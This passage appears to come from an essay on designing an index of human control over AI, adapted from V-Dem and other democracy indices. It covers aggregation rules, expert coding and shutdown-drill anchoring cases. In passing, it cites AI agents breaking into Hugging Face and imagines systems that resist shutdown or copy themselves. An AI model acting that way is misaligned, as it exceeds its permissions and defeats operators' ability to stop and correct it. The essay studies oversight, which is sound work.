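Two index-makers could agree on the thick definition and on every score, and still disagree about which society has the most control, because they combine the scores differently. The plain average of the four parts put Society C first with 0.65, then B with 0.5 and A with 0.25. Suppose another index-maker first averages contestability, exit and meaningful influence, and then averages the result with the score for stopping and correcting. All three societies now score 0.5, because stopping and correcting counts for half of the total instead of a quarter.

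If the index-maker gave stopping three-quarters of the weight, A would score 0.75, B 0.5 and C 0.35. This is the same ranking that the thin definition gives, even though the index uses a thick one. Her choice of weights and aggregation rule can therefore unintentionally cancel the effect of choosing a thick definition.

The rest of the examples use slightly different invented scores, because perfect ones and zeros hide some of the differences between rules.

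| Society | Stop and correct | The additions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

### Which rule fits which parts

*Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data* (Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues, 2016) argues that the rule for combining indicators should follow from how they are related. Some indicators reflect the same underlying trait, as a person's answers on an intelligence test reflect the same ability. One good answer can partly make up for a bad one, and researchers usually take an average. Other indicators together make up the thing being measured. The United Nations, for example, defines human development as a combination of long life, education and income. Researchers can't derive the right formula for such a combination from the data, so they need a theory of how the parts work together.

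| Rule | What it assumes | Where it might fit in a control index |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A high score on one part makes up for a low score on another | Several shutdown drills of the same system |
| Maximum | Any one part is enough | Two managers, either of whom can order a halt |
| Minimum | Every part is necessary, and the weakest sets the level | Detecting, deciding, halting and correcting |
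| Product | Every part is necessary, and a low score on one discounts all the others | The same four steps |
| Ladder | A later part counts only once the earlier ones are in place | Stopping first, then appeals |

One index can use several of these rules at different levels. V-Dem takes the maximum when scoring whether voters chose a president who is both head of state and head of government, because direct election and election by an elected parliament are equally good. For clean elections, it treats eight indicators, including vote buying and ballot fraud, as signs of one underlying quality. It combines them by factor analysis, a statistical method that works much like a weighted average.

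An average is a bad way to combine the scores for the four steps of the thin definition. If an organisation scored 4 out of 4 for detecting, halting and correcting but 0 for deciding, it would average 3, even though nobody there had the authority to order a halt. Taking the minimum would correctly give it 0.

The minimum also has a drawback, as Teorell and colleagues point out, because a single part determines the whole score. If Society A's additions stayed at 0.2 while its ability to stop AI systems fell from 0.9 to 0.3, its minimum would still be 0.2, but its product would fall from 0.18 to 0.06. However, the product shrinks as the number of parts grows. A society with 0.5 on two parts gets 0.25, and one with 0.5 on four parts gets about 0.06, so products from indices with different numbers of parts aren't comparable. Democracy Matrix, another project that measures democracy, multiplies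 the parts and then takes a root, so a society with 0.5 on every part scores 0.5 however many parts there are.

Here is how the three societies do.

| Society | Average | Minimum | Product | Square root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.42 |
| B | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.42 |

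The average ranks A and C equally, above B. Using it means assuming that an excellent off switch makes up for a powerless public, and that good appeals make up for systems nobody can stop. The other rules rank B first. They rest on the assumption that neither part is worth much without the other, so a society is better off being mediocre at both than excellent at one.

The aggregation rule also changes how a thick definition affects the score. An extra attribute can raise an average, but it can only lower a minimum or a product or leave it unchanged. An index-maker who worries that thick definitions let governments offset weak control with complaints offices could keep the thick definition and use a minimum or a product instead of an average.

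However, all four columns treat A and C symmetrically, so none can give special status to stopping a system as the ability that gives votes about it any value. A rule that does so has to treat the parts differently.

### The ladder

The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy has seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Skaaning and colleagues coded six yes-or-no conditions for every independent country from 1800 to 2013. The conditions are in a fixed order, and a country's level is the number it meets before failing one.

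| Level | What a country needs in addition to the previous levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: it has no national elections | Saudi Arabia in 1990 |
| 1 | Elections, even if only one party or no party may stand | The Soviet Union |
| 2 | More than one party in elections to the legislature | Denmark in the late 19th century, when the government answered to the king |
| 3 | An elected executive | Rwanda in recent years |
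| 4 | Elections that the opposition could win | Britain for much of the 19th century |
| 5 | The vote for virtually all men, or virtually all women | Switzerland in 1960 |
| 6 | The vote for virtually all adults | Australia in 1904 |

About a quarter of the country-years in the data are at level 0, and slightly more are at level 6. In 1904 Australia was the only one of 53 independent countries at the top level. It qualified even though a 1902 law had kept most Indigenous Australians from voting, because the coders overlook exclusions that affect only small groups. They also ignore informal barriers to voting, such as those in the American South before 1965.

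The most controversial decision was to put competition before suffrage on the ladder. Skaaning and colleagues accept that the two vary separately in practice, but they argue that the vote is a way of choosing and punishing leaders, so it has no value if the rulers cannot lose. They don't think that universal suffrage made Soviet Russia more democratic than Russia under the tsars, or that North Korea would become less democratic if it took the vote away from some of its citizens. The ladder reflects this view, whereas an average would give a country credit for suffrage even without competition. But by the same rules, contested elections for a white minority would put apartheid South Africa at level 4, above a country where everyone can vote and the government always wins. Someone who thinks democracy is mainly about who is included would put suffrage before competition.

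The index also handles Botswana differently from the alternation rule, which required a change of power. Coders use outside observers' reports to judge whether parties could campaign freely and whether fraud decided the result. A defeat for the ruling party is strong evidence of competition but not a requirement, so a popular party can keep winning without its country being classified as a dictatorship. This seems fairer, though it brings back some of the judgement that the alternation rule was designed to remove.

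A ladder for control might require at level 1 that operators can stop the largest AI systems, and at level 2 that the public also has real powers of appeal, exit and influence. To place a society on the ladder, someone has to decide what counts as passing each level.

| Pass mark | Society A | Society B | Society C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 0 |
| 0.6 | Level 1 | Level 0 | Level 0 |

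Society B drops from first place to joint last because the pass mark moved by a tenth. Skaaning and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by choosing conditions that are already close to yes-or-no, such as whether a country bans opposition parties. The reliability of a shutdown has no such natural cutoff, except perhaps whether the shutdown has been tested.

A ladder also leaves out information. Society C could double the number of successful appeals against its banks' lending models and still be at level 0, no matter how easily the banks can correct those models. A control ladder would probably work only if coders built it for one class of systems at a time.

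### V-Dem's compromise

Political scientists disagree about whether strength in one part of democracy can make up for weakness in another. Giovanni Sartori held that every defining attribute of a concept is necessary, which supports multiplying the scores for the parts. Others think the members of a concept are like a family, sharing many features but no single feature common to all, which supports adding the scores. In *Methodology*, the current description of how V-Dem works, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) think both views are right. If elections are fraudulent, it hardly matters that every adult may vote. But people without the vote are better off if they can organise, strike and read a free press, as Swiss women could before 1971, than if they can do none of these things, as in Mussolini's Italy.

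V-Dem's electoral index has five parts, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S) and freedom of expression (X). The index gives equal weight to the product of these scores and their weighted average.

Electoral index = 0.5 × (O × C × A × S × X) + 0.5 × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4)

If a country scores 0.95 on everything, the product is about 0.77, the weighted average is 0.95, and the index is about 0.86. If the country then takes the vote away from half its adults, suffrage falls to 0.5, the product to 0.41 and the average to 0.89. The index drops to 0.65, close to the 0.64 that Switzerland scored for 1950.

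Elected officials and suffrage have half the weight of the other parts in the average because, according to Teorell and colleagues, governments can easily adopt them as a façade, as many communist states did. In a control index, a right of appeal can also be a façade, since a legislature can create one quickly. An index-maker could reasonably give less weight to any part that a government can satisfy with a statute, but a stricter question is better because a lower weight also penalises governments whose appeals work.

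The formula's average and product are useful for different kinds of countries. Teorell and colleagues found that the average could be as high as 0.77 in countries where the product was zero. The average can therefore rise when a dictatorship stops censoring its newspapers, even if its first free election is years away. The product is better for telling fairly democratic countries apart.

V-Dem's choice of formula has little effect on its rankings. Coppedge and colleagues tried several alternatives, including a pure product, a pure average and one that gave suffrage six times the weight of the other parts in the average. The results all correlated with the official index at between 0.94 and 0.99, because most of the parts rise and fall together. Countries with free expression, for example, nearly always have free association. Nobody knows whether the parts of control behave this way. The formula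 will make little difference if rich, well-run countries have both reliable off switches and good appeals, but it may largely determine the rankings if real countries look like A and C.

### The liberal index and its exponent

The index for liberal democracy starts with the electoral index and adds a liberal component, which is itself the average of three things: individual liberty and equality before the law, the power of the courts over the executive, and the power of the legislature over it. With E for the electoral index and L for the liberal component, the formula in the 2026 *Methodology* is:

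Liberal index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

V-Dem uses the same formula for its participatory, deliberative and egalitarian indices, with a different component in place of L. The last term is the interaction, which is large only when both parts are large. It makes the same increase in L add more to the liberal democracy index as elections improve. Raising L by 0.1 adds 0.025 in a country with no electoral democracy and 0.075 in a country with a perfect score for electoral democracy.

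The odd-looking exponent comes from a decision about one imaginary country. V-Dem's researchers wanted a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component to score 0.5 overall. They chose that point because, in practice, people tend to regard countries above 0.5 on the electoral index as electoral democracies in a minimal sense. If x stands for 0.5 raised to the unknown power, the requirement is:

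0.5 = 0.25x + 0.25 + 0.5x

This gives x = 1/3. The exponent that turns 0.5 into 1/3 is log₂ 3, or about 1.585. Without this exponent, the imaginary country would have scored 0.625.

For the three societies, stopping and correcting replace E in the formula, and the additions replace L.

| Society | Stopping, raised to 1.585 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.846 | 0.212 + 0.050 + 0.085 | 0.35 |
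| B | 0.333 | 0.083 + 0.125 + 0.083 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.078 | 0.020 + 0.225 + 0.035 | 0.28 |

The order is now A, B, C, which fits the view that stopping is the core of control and everything else builds on it. The person who chose which part to put in the place of E built that view into the formula. If she thought instead that a society's control consists mainly of its people's power to appeal, leave and influence, with off switches as a useful supplement, she could swap the two parts, and the order would be C, B, A.

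Only the exponent separates A from C. With an exponent of 1, they would tie at 0.365, just behind B at 0.375. The ranking is fragile even with the exponent. On the original scores, where A had a perfect switch and no appeals, A and C both come to about 0.25, and B leads with 0.29.

The formula also gives the core less special treatment than it appears to. A society that can stop every AI system but has no appeals, exit or influence scores 0.25, the same as a society that can't stop any AI system but has perfect appeals, exit and influence. The exponent lowers middling scores for the core but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. A product or a ladder would better suit anyone who thinks that a society without a working stop has no control at all.

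V-Dem's researchers say they arrived at the formula tentatively, after long discussions. They could draw on decades of argument about which countries were democracies when they chose the anchor, but the makers of a control index would have to invent one. They might ask, for instance, how they would score a society where half of the largest systems stop on command and everything else is perfect. If they would give it 0.3, the exponent should be higher.

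The formula does fix one failure of the plain average. In the invented history of Society C, the score for stopping fell from 0.8 to 0.2 while the additions improved from 0.6 to 0.8, and the average of the four parts stayed at 0.65 throughout. The V-Dem-style score would have fallen from 0.54 to 0.25. Someone who saw only that score would know that control had become much worse, but not which part had fallen.

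### Multiplying rights by quality

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel took multiplication further in their index of effective democracy. They argued that a country with free elections but no rule of law is not fully democratic, so they multiplied Freedom House's ratings of formal rights by a measure of freedom from corruption. In an invented example, a country with free elections but widespread corruption might get 0.9 for rights and 0.3 for freedom from corruption, for a score of 0.27. An autocracy with little corruption would get the same score if it had 0.3 for rights and 0.9 for freedom from corruption.

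Knutsen (2010), in *Measuring Effective Democracy*, sympathises with the aim of measuring substance as well as form, but finds that the index's scores are often highly misleading and favour rich Western countries. Inglehart and Welzel used the index to test their own version of modernisation theory, and got very strong results. But rich countries tend to be less corrupt, so a measure of democracy that includes corruption will be related to wealth partly because of how it is built. *Democracy without Democratic Values*, a rejoinder to the two researchers, reports that their evidence disappears when a more pertinent measure of democracy replaces the ones based on corruption.

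A later defence of the index, also called *Measuring effective democracy*, replies that its scores are meant to differ from those of other indices, because the others neglect whether rights have any substance. That is a fair answer to anyone who objects merely that the index disagrees with Freedom House. The defence also claims that the index correlates more strongly than its rivals with the things that should, in theory, accompany democracy. This is less persuasive, because a measure that included corruption would correlate strongly with wealth whether or not it measured democracy better.

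Knutsen also warns index-makers to consider the level of measurement, meaning how much information the numbers on a scale really contain. The example below has two agencies, each scored separately on its legal power to stop AI systems and the quality of its staff.

| | Scale from 0 to 4 | Product | Same answers on a scale from 1 to 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency 1 | Power 4, quality 1 | 4 | Power 5, quality 2 | 10 |
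| Agency 2 | Power 2, quality 2 | 4 | Power 3, quality 3 | 9 |

Relabelling the answers breaks the tie. A product makes sense only if 0 means "none" and 4 means twice as much as 2, and we can't assume this for the five-point halting scale. A stop that worked under pressure is not clearly twice as good as one nobody has tried. An average has a milder form of the same problem, because it makes sense only if all the steps on a scale are the same size.

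When V-Dem has information about both the law and the practice, it relies mainly on the practice. A control index could do the same by asking coders whether AI systems actually halted in unannounced drills. The answer already reflects the quality of the staff, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by a separate rating of the government. If the index instead followed Inglehart and Welzel and multiplied a country's AI laws by a general rating of its government, rich countries would do well even if their regulators had never stopped a single system.

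### What exactly gets the score

The three societies each had one score for the ability to stop AI, but a real country has thousands of AI systems. That ability depends on the particular system and who operates it, while meaningful influence is a property of the whole society. An index-maker therefore has to combine the stopping scores into one national score before she can put it in a formula with meaningful influence.

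Suppose a country has 100 large systems. Operators can reliably stop 99 of them, which score 1, and cannot stop the last, which scores 0. The average is 0.99 and the minimum is 0. If the last system approves store credit, 0.99 is a reasonable summary, because that system accounts for about a hundredth of the possible damage. If it can break into other companies' computers and copy itself, the minimum is more accurate, because being able to stop the other 99 does not limit the damage it could do.

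Averages are also easy to manipulate. A developer with one system that will not stop could raise its country's average by registering every version of its harmless chatbots as a separate system. Weighting each system by its number of users would prevent that, but it would give no weight to OpenAI's test agents, which had no public users when they broke into Hugging Face.

Padding cannot raise the minimum, but the minimum is very sensitive to coding mistakes. If coders have a 1 percent chance of wrongly failing any given system, the chance that they wrongly fail at least one of 100 is about 63 percent. A country with many systems would therefore tend to score lower than a country with few, even if it managed each one just as well. A country with no large AI systems would have no minimum, so the index should leave its thin score blank rather than rank it first.

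The index might reasonably average the scores of systems that can do only limited harm and report separately on the most capable ones, listing how many there are, how many failed a shutdown drill and how badly the worst one did. Its compilers would need to revise the boundary between the two groups regularly as capabilities grow, and rescore earlier years to match.

Combining the parts is harder when countries use foreign models. If ministries in Kenya and the United States use the same American model, the technical ability to halt it is the same for both, but only American officials could order the developer to do it. Kenya's government could only stop using the model, which is collective exit. Skaaning and colleagues faced a similar problem with countries constrained by foreign powers or treaties. They score a country on the policies it has the power to decide, so it can reach level 6 without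 being fully sovereign. Applied to AI, this rule would let Kenya score well for governing the few things it controls. It would be more honest to record the share of important AI systems used in Kenya that its government could compel the developers to stop.

Even if every country's score were perfectly accurate, the headline figure would depend on what the index-maker counts. Democracy Without Borders reports V-Dem's estimate that 74 percent of the world's people now live in autocracies. That figure weights countries by population, and four of the five most populous are autocracies in V-Dem's data. A count of countries would give India and Iceland equal weight. An index of control over AI could also count systems. These three counts could give different results, since good control could cover most systems and most countries but only a minority of people.

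V-Dem's researchers say that their data describe countries, and that measuring democracy within companies or across the whole world may need different concepts and methods. An AI control index can hardly leave out companies, because they operate most of the systems. It would probably need one dataset for developers and their systems and another for societies, with a published rule for connecting them.

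### One number, two, or all of them

A single headline number is the easiest result to report and to misread. Every rule discussed so far depends on a judgment about how much one kind of control is worth compared with another, and a newspaper that prints "0.55" will not print that judgment. An index-maker who wants a headline number can make misreading less likely by choosing a rule that gives a much lower score when any part collapses, and by publishing the results under other rules. The choice of rule hardly matters for a country that is in the top ten under all of them, but readers should know if a country moves from first to last.

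Separate thin and thick indices would avoid having to decide how much appeals count relative to off switches. The thick index would contain only what the thick definition adds, since otherwise the ability to stop an AI system would count twice. V-Dem's components work this way. Its liberal component, for example, leaves out elections and measures only what is distinctive about the liberal idea. None of societies A, B and C scores higher than another on both indices, so the two scores would not rank them. Some readers will find that unsatisfying, but it accurately reflects a disagreement about values. The two scores can still rank many other pairs of societies. For example, a society with 0.6 on both has more control than B, however the parts are weighted.

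With two numbers, each government would also be tempted to quote only the one it likes. Society A's minister would advertise 0.9 for stopping, and Society C's would advertise 0.9 for the additions. Publishing both scores in the same table and press release would make this a little harder.

Publishing every indicator without combining them gives researchers the most freedom. They can test whether appeals make systems safer, or build an index around their own definition. But few ministers will read 40 separate scores, and an advocate can nearly always find three that support her case. Publishing the scores separately also doesn't avoid aggregation, because readers who skim them and form an impression of a country are combining the indicators themselves, by a rule that nobody can inspect.

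Most of the large democracy projects publish at more than one level of aggregation. The V-Dem dataset (2026) has several hundred indicators alongside the five overall indices. V-Dem also lists the additive and multiplicative halves of its electoral index as separate measures, so a researcher who rejects the compromise between them can use the half she prefers. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes measuring trends in a broad range of democratic attributes. Coppedge and colleagues compare V-Dem's scheme to a Lego set that other people can take apart and reassemble.

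A control index could follow V-Dem with little extra work, since coders have to score the indicators anyway. It could publish the indicators, a thin index and an index of the additions, and leave out the headline score until there are enough real scores to show whether the choice of formula changes the ranking. A headline score would do little harm if an average, a product and a V-Dem-style formula all gave nearly the same ranking. If the rankings differed as much as they do for A, B and C, any single score would mostly reflect its makers' preferred formula.

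## Whether experts can code thin and thick indicators reliably

No aggregation rule can correct unreliable scores. If two specialists study the same shutdown drill and one gives the operator a 1 and the other a 3, the operator's score depends on which specialist the index-maker recruited. V-Dem has worked on this problem for more than a decade, and the makers of a control index would probably start by copying its procedure.

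### How V-Dem turns opinions into data

Coppedge and colleagues describe a procedure with roughly six steps.

1. Scholars write narrow questions. Coders mostly score specific things, such as how much violence between civilians accompanied an election, from 0 (widespread, with many deaths) to 4 (none). In 2011 more than 120 experts tried out the questions on 12 countries, and V-Dem then revised them.
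2. V-Dem looks for at least five coders for each question in each country. At least three should be nationals or permanent residents, and close ties to a party or to senior officials disqualify a candidate. V-Dem keeps the coders' names secret because some governments might punish them.
3. Each coder works alone. She scores every year and says how confident she is in each score.
4. Many coders also score short invented cases, called anchoring vignettes, which contain all the facts they need. Between 600 and 700 coders have scored at least one extra country as well. This lets V-Dem compare coders who know different places.
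5. A statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each coder is, and adjusts for both.
6. V-Dem publishes a best estimate for each score with a range around it. According to the model, the true value has a 68 percent chance of lying within that range.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose Ana gives her country a 2 for press freedom and Bo gives his a 3. When they score the same anchoring cases, Ana's scores are usually one point lower than Bo's. Her 2 and his 3 therefore probably describe similar conditions, and the model places the two countries close together. If a third coder tends to give high scores where everyone else gives low ones, the model estimates that she is less reliable and gives her scores less weight.

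V-Dem publishes a wide uncertainty range for a score when its coders disagree or when few of them know the country well. It carries this uncertainty into its overall indices, so an index built from uncertain scores also has a wide range.

Expert coding is expensive. Lindberg and Medzihorsky (2020), in *Data for Politics*, recall that V-Dem's founders expected to need two or three years and less than $1 million. They spent over $4.5 million between 2010 and 2016, and running the project then cost about $1 million a year. A control index would have far fewer questions, but its budget would also have to cover drills and test appeals.

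### Two anchoring cases for AI

The first invented case is for a thin indicator, the five-point scale for halting a system.

> A power company uses an AI system to balance the supply of electricity. In March an outside inspector watched an unannounced shutdown drill. Of the system's 50 running copies, 47 stopped within five minutes. The other three were at a contractor and stopped two hours later, after somebody phoned. In September the company installed a more capable version and has not held another drill since.

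The second is for a thick indicator, the draft question about what happened when most of the public opposed a planned use of AI in a public service. A score of 0 means the plan went ahead unchanged, and 4 means the agency dropped or changed it before launch.

> A city plans to let an AI system decide which families social workers visit. In a survey, 62 percent of residents oppose the plan. The city delays the launch by six months, holds four hearings, and adds a rule that a social worker must approve each decision. In the first three months after the launch, social workers approve 97 percent of the system's decisions.

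Reasonable coders could disagree about both cases.

| Case | Score | A coder's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | 1 | Three copies kept running, so the drill failed |
| Power company | 2 | The drill succeeded, but nobody has tested the new version |
| Power company | 3 | An outsider saw nearly all the copies stop |
| City | 4 | The city changed the plan before launch |
| City | 2 | The city changed the plan, but residents opposed the whole idea |
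| City | 1 | With 97 percent approval, the new rule changes almost nothing |

Two more rules would settle most of the disagreement about the power company: how many copies must stop within what time, and whether a new version invalidates earlier tests. The disagreement about the city is harder to settle. Even if a rule counted only changes that address the public's objection, coders would have to judge what residents objected to and whether 97 percent approval reflects careless social workers or a good system. A second survey and a test with planted errors would help, but few cities would have either.

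Anchoring cases are useful partly because they expose such problems early. If coders' scores for the city ranged from 1 to 4, the index-maker would know to revise the question before anyone used it on a real city. The statistical model would not solve this problem by itself. It can correct for a coder who is always a point too strict, but not for coders who interpret the question differently.

Thin indicators can also require a lot of judgement. The decision step concerns whether someone with authority would order a halt when it mattered, which a count of past events may not show. Lindberg and Medzihorsky discuss a similar problem with press freedom. The number of harassed journalists is usually about zero in both Sweden, where officials leave journalists alone, and North Korea, where nobody dares to criticise the government. V-Dem therefore asks experts how likely harassment would be if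 a journalist did criticise the government.

The number of managers who lose their jobs for halting an AI system could also be zero either because managers can halt one without being punished or because they are too afraid to try. A coder would therefore have to judge what would happen to a manager who did. That question belongs to the thin definition, but it is no easier to answer than many questions about appeals.

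### How much coders and indices agree

V-Dem's coders disagree more than its graphs might suggest. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, by Little and Meng, reports that the standard deviation among coders answering the same question is usually 20 to 25 percent of the scale, or 0.8 to 1 point on a scale from 0 to 4. On the halting scale, one point can separate a shutdown procedure that nobody has tried from one that an outsider has seen work.

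Averaging the coders' scores reduces error if they make independent mistakes. With a standard deviation of 0.9 and five coders, the typical error in the average is about 0.4 of a point (0.9/√5). Averaging does not reduce an error that all the coders share.

Indices can also appear to agree more than they do. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no such relationship. V-Dem's electoral index correlates at 0.85 with Polity2 and at 0.90 with Freedom House's Political Rights Index. Those two correlate with each other at 0.88, but that figure falls to 0.63 without the countries that have Freedom House's top two scores, according to the National Research Council's review. Some of the fall is expected, because correlations usually shrink when the remaining cases are more alike. Still, much of the agreement comes from countries that almost everyone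 already considers democratic. A control index might have few such easy cases, since no society has a long record of controlling very capable AI systems.

In Freedom House's data, the seven components, which range from elections to personal freedoms, correlate with one another at 0.86 or more. The components may actually go together, or the coders may form a general impression of a country and score every component to match. If coders of a control index did the latter, a company they trusted would get high scores for both its off switches and its appeals. The thin and thick indices would then rank companies in nearly the same order, and the index-maker might wrongly conclude that the choice of definition hardly matters.

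V-Dem reduces this risk by dividing its questions into themes and giving coders only the themes they know. A control index could have engineers score shutdowns and lawyers score appeals, with neither group seeing the other's scores.

### The dispute over democratic backsliding

In 2024 political scientists argued about whether coders around the world had been making the same mistake. V-Dem's and Freedom House's average scores had fallen modestly over the previous decade, and many people concluded that democracy was declining. Little and Meng pointed out that these scores depend heavily on judgement, and looked instead for indicators that qualified people with the same information would code the same way.

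| What Little and Meng counted | What they found |
|---|---|
| How often ruling parties lose elections | No clear trend since about 2000 |
| Winners' shares of votes and seats | Slightly lower, if anything, in recent years |
| Whether elections offer a choice of parties (from 0 to 1) | A rise from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then little change |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits, 2000 to 2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases where a limit applied, with no clear trend |
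| Journalists in jail | A rise since about 2000 |
| Murders of journalists | A fall since about 2008 |

They also combined 12 indicators into a simple index, which in 2020 was almost as high as it had ever been. They accepted that democracy had declined in some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, but found little evidence of a decline worldwide.

Their main explanation was that coders might have become harsher. News about threats to democracy had increased, so coders might notice more bad behaviour even if there was no more of it, or might judge the same behaviour more severely. V-Dem's model adjusts for coders who are always strict, but it assumes that each coder's standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng also considered whether leaders had switched to subtler methods. They could not rule this out, but they thought the claim that democracy was declining only in ways that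 facts could not reveal needed stronger evidence.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, defended the coders. The group, which includes several of V-Dem's leaders, called the suspected problem "bad-vibes bias" and looked for signs of it in V-Dem's data:

- Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index fell clearly in 32 countries and rose clearly in 11, while more than 100 showed no clear change. A general gloom should have lowered scores more evenly.
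- Where democracy declined, scores for free expression and the treatment of civil society were among those that fell most often. Scores for matters such as vote buying were the least likely to fall.
- Coders can revise their old scores. Fewer than 1.4 percent of them did so for the relevant questions in 2019 or later, and the revisions were not systematically more pessimistic.

Knutsen and colleagues also criticised the supposedly objective data. In published checks of the election dataset that Little and Meng used, two coders agreed 58 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the question, with an average of 83 percent across questions, so even factual coding involves judgement.

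Little and Meng's index also gives some strange results. China has a perfect score of 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, mainly because its constitution had term limits. Turkey's highest score is for 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned that their index was unsuitable for judging individual countries. Random errors might cancel out in a world average, but these errors may not be random. At least a quarter of the indicators are missing in 43 percent of cases (one country in one year), and data are missing more often where V-Dem records a decline.

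This seriously weakens the case for using Little and Meng's index as a yardstick, but it weakens their suspicion about coders less. A coder who had become gloomier might score 2022 harshly without revising her scores for 2012, so the lack of revisions is weak evidence against that suspicion. Gloom might also affect only the scores of countries that were often in the news. Knutsen and colleagues accept that V-Dem's model probably could not correct for all of a country's coders becoming stricter together. The difference between questions is better evidence for Knutsen and colleagues, because a general mood would probably have lowered scores for vote buying too.

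Replying for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024) attributed the gap to the range of things the organisation measures and disputed that an American media echo chamber had influenced its analysts. In a later response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) noted that everyone in the dispute agrees that democracy is declining in at least some countries. The evidence seems to support a real decline in a minority of countries, but there is some uncertainty about how much a change in coders' standards has exaggerated it.

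### What the dispute means for each definition

A control index based on shutdown drills could make the same mistake as a democracy index based on lost elections. Suppose a company passes every drill from 2027 to 2031. Over the same years, it raises the number of signatures needed for a real halt from one to four and denies promotion to a manager who stopped a system because of a false alarm. The drill record would not change, but an expert who interviewed the staff would probably notice that control was weakening.

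Coders who rely on judgement could make the opposite mistake. After reading for months about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, they might take a more negative view of AI in general. If they lowered their scores for appeals against benefit decisions that year without any new facts about appeals, the index-maker should suspect that the news had influenced them.

Thick indicators are probably more exposed to this problem than thin ones, but there are exceptions on both sides. Only the thick definition includes exit, yet part of it can be checked as a fact, by seeing whether a test customer gets a service without AI. The thin definition includes stopping, and coders have to use judgement to score whether a manager would dare to order a halt. An index-maker should therefore decide how to check the scores for each question separately.

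One inexpensive check would be to give coders the same anchoring cases every year. The power company's case never changes, so if its average score fell from 2.4 to 1.8, the coders' standards must have risen. In a related practice, V-Dem has since 2020 asked new coders to score selected years as far back as 1900, so that they do not judge the present only against the recent past. But an anchoring case supplies all the relevant facts, and gloom may affect scores most when coders have to guess at missing ones. Stable scores for the power company would therefore not prove that gloom had no effect.

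Another check is to predict experts' scores from observable facts, as Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues do in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. For a control index, a researcher could work out how drill results, halting times and successful appeals predicted coders' scores in the first few years. If coders later became much harsher than the facts predicted, she would know where to investigate. She might find that the mood had changed, or that the coders had noticed an erosion of control that the facts did not capture.

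### Who could score AI systems

Coppedge and colleagues observe that even a secretive government cannot hide the existence of an election. An AI company, however, can keep a failed shutdown secret, so the people who know enough to score it may also have the most reason to be lenient.

| Possible coder | What she could see | Why her score might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee | Drills, records and who can really order a halt | Her salary and shares depend on the company |
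| Former employee | The same, until she left | Her knowledge is out of date, and she may have shares or a grievance |
| Outside tester | Whatever the company shows her | She may want another contract |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets her demand | She may be judging her own agency's work |
| Academic | Published documents and known incidents | She may depend on AI companies for research money or access to models |
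| Lawyer for benefit claimants | How appeals turn out | She mostly sees cases that went wrong |

V-Dem would probably reject the first candidate, because it avoids coders who depend on those they score. It also wants most of its coders to know a country from the inside. V-Dem can find people who meet both requirements because a government has millions of citizens who are independent of it, but nearly everyone who knows a company's shutdown system has worked for the company or signed a contract with it. Inside knowledge does not always make people lenient, and V-Dem's domestic coders are harsher than its foreign ones. However, most of those domestic coders have no financial stake in their government comparable to the shares an employee may own in a company.

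The experts' anonymity would also be harder to protect. If only eight people understood how a company halts its largest model, the company could probably guess which of them had given it a score of 1.

The thin definition loses some of its advantage in practice because few independent people know the facts about the largest systems. Questions about appeals and exit need more judgement, but thousands of lawyers, caseworkers and customers can see what happens. A country's score for contestability could be more reliable than its score for stopping because more people could check it.

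An index-maker could partly solve this by separating the people who collect evidence from the people who score it. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would observe drills and interview staff, then give the same file to five coders with no ties to the company. The coders would not need inside knowledge, though the inspectors would need to know where to look.

Coders could also belong to opposed camps. Some specialists think advanced AI could kill everyone, and others think such fears distract from the harm AI already does. If three coders from one camp gave a company a 0 and three from the other gave it a 4, the average of 2 would match no coder's opinion. A model like V-Dem's would show wide uncertainty in this case. But if five coders came from one camp and one from the other, the model might treat the lone coder as unreliable, even if she was right.

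Anchoring cases can help to explain a split. The average scores below are invented.

| | Worried camp | Sceptical camp | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring case | 1.5 | 2.5 | The camps have different standards |
| Real company | 1.5 | 2.5 | The same difference, which the model can adjust for |
| Anchoring case | 2.0 | 2.0 | The camps have the same standards |
| Real company | 1.0 | 3.0 | They have different beliefs about facts that nobody has shown them |

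Statistical adjustment would be the wrong remedy in the second pair, because an inspection might settle the disagreement. The index-maker should also ask coders about their general views on AI and check whether those views predict their scores. Knutsen and colleagues report a similar check on V-Dem's corruption data, which found that experts who supported free markets were no more likely than others to rate free-market economies as less corrupt. That is encouraging, but opinions about corruption may be less polarised than opinions about AI.

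### The AI Safety Index as a trial run

The closest working example of expert scoring for AI is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that aims to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The July 2026 edition of the index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It measures safety practices rather than human control, and no indicator covers whether people can appeal against an AI decision or refuse an AI service.

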